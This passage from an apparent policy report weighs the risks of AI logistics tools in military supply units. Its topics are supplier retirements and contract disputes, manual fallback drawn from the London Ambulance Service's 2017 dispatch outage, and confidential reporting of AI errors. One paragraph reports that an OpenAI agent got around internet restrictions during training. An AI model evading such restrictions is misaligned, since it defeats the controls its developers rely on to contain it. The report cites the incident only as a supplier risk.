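A tool can also stop working for reasons unrelated to its answers. The supplier may have an outage, retire the model, lose the contract or decide that its own product is unsafe.

When a supplier retires a model, the unit usually gets a newer one, and the old test result no longer applies. Under Hegseth's 30-day target, this could happen several times a year, so a stored set of hidden test cases would be worth far more than the effort of making it.

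A contract dispute can take a tool away just as suddenly. Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days and to use models without usage policies that restrict lawful military use. A supplier that refuses could lose the work, and a supply unit could then lose its planning tool over a disagreement about weapons. A unit can also lose a tool when the Army chooses a competitor's. Anduril and Lockheed Martin built rival versions of NGC2 for two divisions until June 2026, when the Army chose Anduril's data software as the common standard. The division that had learned Lockheed's version will presumably have to learn another.

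OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how a supplier's safety problem could affect its customers. After one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Inference with tool use means running a finished model that can query databases or operate other software, as a planning agent does when it looks up stocks and drafts orders.

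News agencies described the pause mainly as a halt to training, and it isn't clear that any customer lost access. The Army's Ask Chief was due to launch on an older model, so the pause probably didn't affect it. But OpenAI tied the restart to better safeguards rather than a date, so a unit that depended on such a model couldn't have planned around the gap.

A contract can reduce these losses. It can require several months' notice before a model changes, let the force keep running the old version during that time, and guarantee a copy of the unit's data in a format that other software can read. The force can also keep a smaller model on its own computers, which no supplier can switch off remotely, but that model needs its own testing and maintenance. Hegseth's strategy helps because it requires suppliers to document their connections well enough for another company to replace a part.

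### Rehearsing the fallback

When the London Ambulance Service's newer dispatch software failed at 12:30 am on New Year's Day 2017, staff switched to paper and a card index, as they had been trained to do. They worked that way for about six hours, according to the service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017), but the method was too slow to keep up. The service normally gets 700 to 800 calls between midnight and 6 am, but more than 2,500 on New Year's Day. Other agencies had to answer 494 of the calls. One patient who died may have received treatment late because of the outage and the number of calls.

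The software was back within 90 minutes. Returning to normal took another four hours, partly because staff had to enter the paper records while new calls kept arriving.

That April, the service deliberately switched to paper to install an update. The update failed, so staff restored the old version and stayed on paper until 1:30 pm, with no measurable delays. A rehearsal on a quiet night is therefore a poor guide to how staff will cope on the worst night of the year. Suppose a supply tool plans 40 deliveries a day and the staff can plan 10 by hand. In two days without the tool, they can plan only 20 of the 80 deliveries requested, leaving 60 waiting. The staff should rehearse choosing which 20 to plan first as well as filling in the forms.

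Several of the ambulance service's improvements would suit a logistics staff:

- Cards on each desk list the minimum information that every paper form needs.
- Supervisors check the forms while staff are filling them in, so mistakes don't pile up.
- Ambulance crews practise too, because the control room depends on what they report.
- Each paper record has a number that staff carry over to the computer, so they can match the two afterwards.
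- Before the software returns to service, engineers go through a checklist of its files and settings.

The service planned an average of 2.5 maintenance outages a year, enough for each of its five shifts to practise once every two years. That seems too infrequent, since the 1993 inquiry team found that staff had lost skills in the months between their training and the launch. London Ambulance Service also adopted regular refresher training, which a supply staff could combine with the parallel manual work in a limited release. If ten planners take turns planning one delivery a day by hand, each practises every ten days, and the unit also gets comparison data.

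Axios reported that some soldiers at the 2026 desert test kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use the new tablets. This worked because they had already learned to track a battle by hand. Recruits who start on tablets will have to learn that separately, and commanders will have to find time to teach a skill that looks unnecessary on most days.

### Reporting failures

Armed forces have long had ways to report accidents, defective parts and mistakes in manuals, but AI errors fit these categories badly. If an AI repair assistant gives the wrong torque value from a correct manual, the bolt isn't defective and the manual needs no change. If an inspector catches the mistake, there is no accident either. The mechanic may correct the value and tell nobody, and another unit can get the same wrong answer the next day.

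The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but it exempts purely military tools. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on press reports, and journalists rarely hear about logistics errors such as a misdirected fuel truck. The unclassified text of Hegseth's strategy sets up monthly reports on speed but doesn't mention reports of failures.

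Civil aviation has a better model in the confidential system that NASA runs in the United States, through which pilots and mechanics can report mistakes that caused no accident. Confidentiality matters because people who expect punishment keep quiet. The London inquiry team thought managers' "fear of failure" may have kept them from seeing the dispatch system's problems.

An error report on a logistics tool could be short. It would need the software version, the time, the input, the output, what the person did with the output, how they noticed the error and any harm that followed. Reports should also cover errors that reviewers caught, since these are much more common than disasters and come from the same faults. If five units had each caught a wrong answer about the same pump, a central office could warn the others before one of them missed the error.
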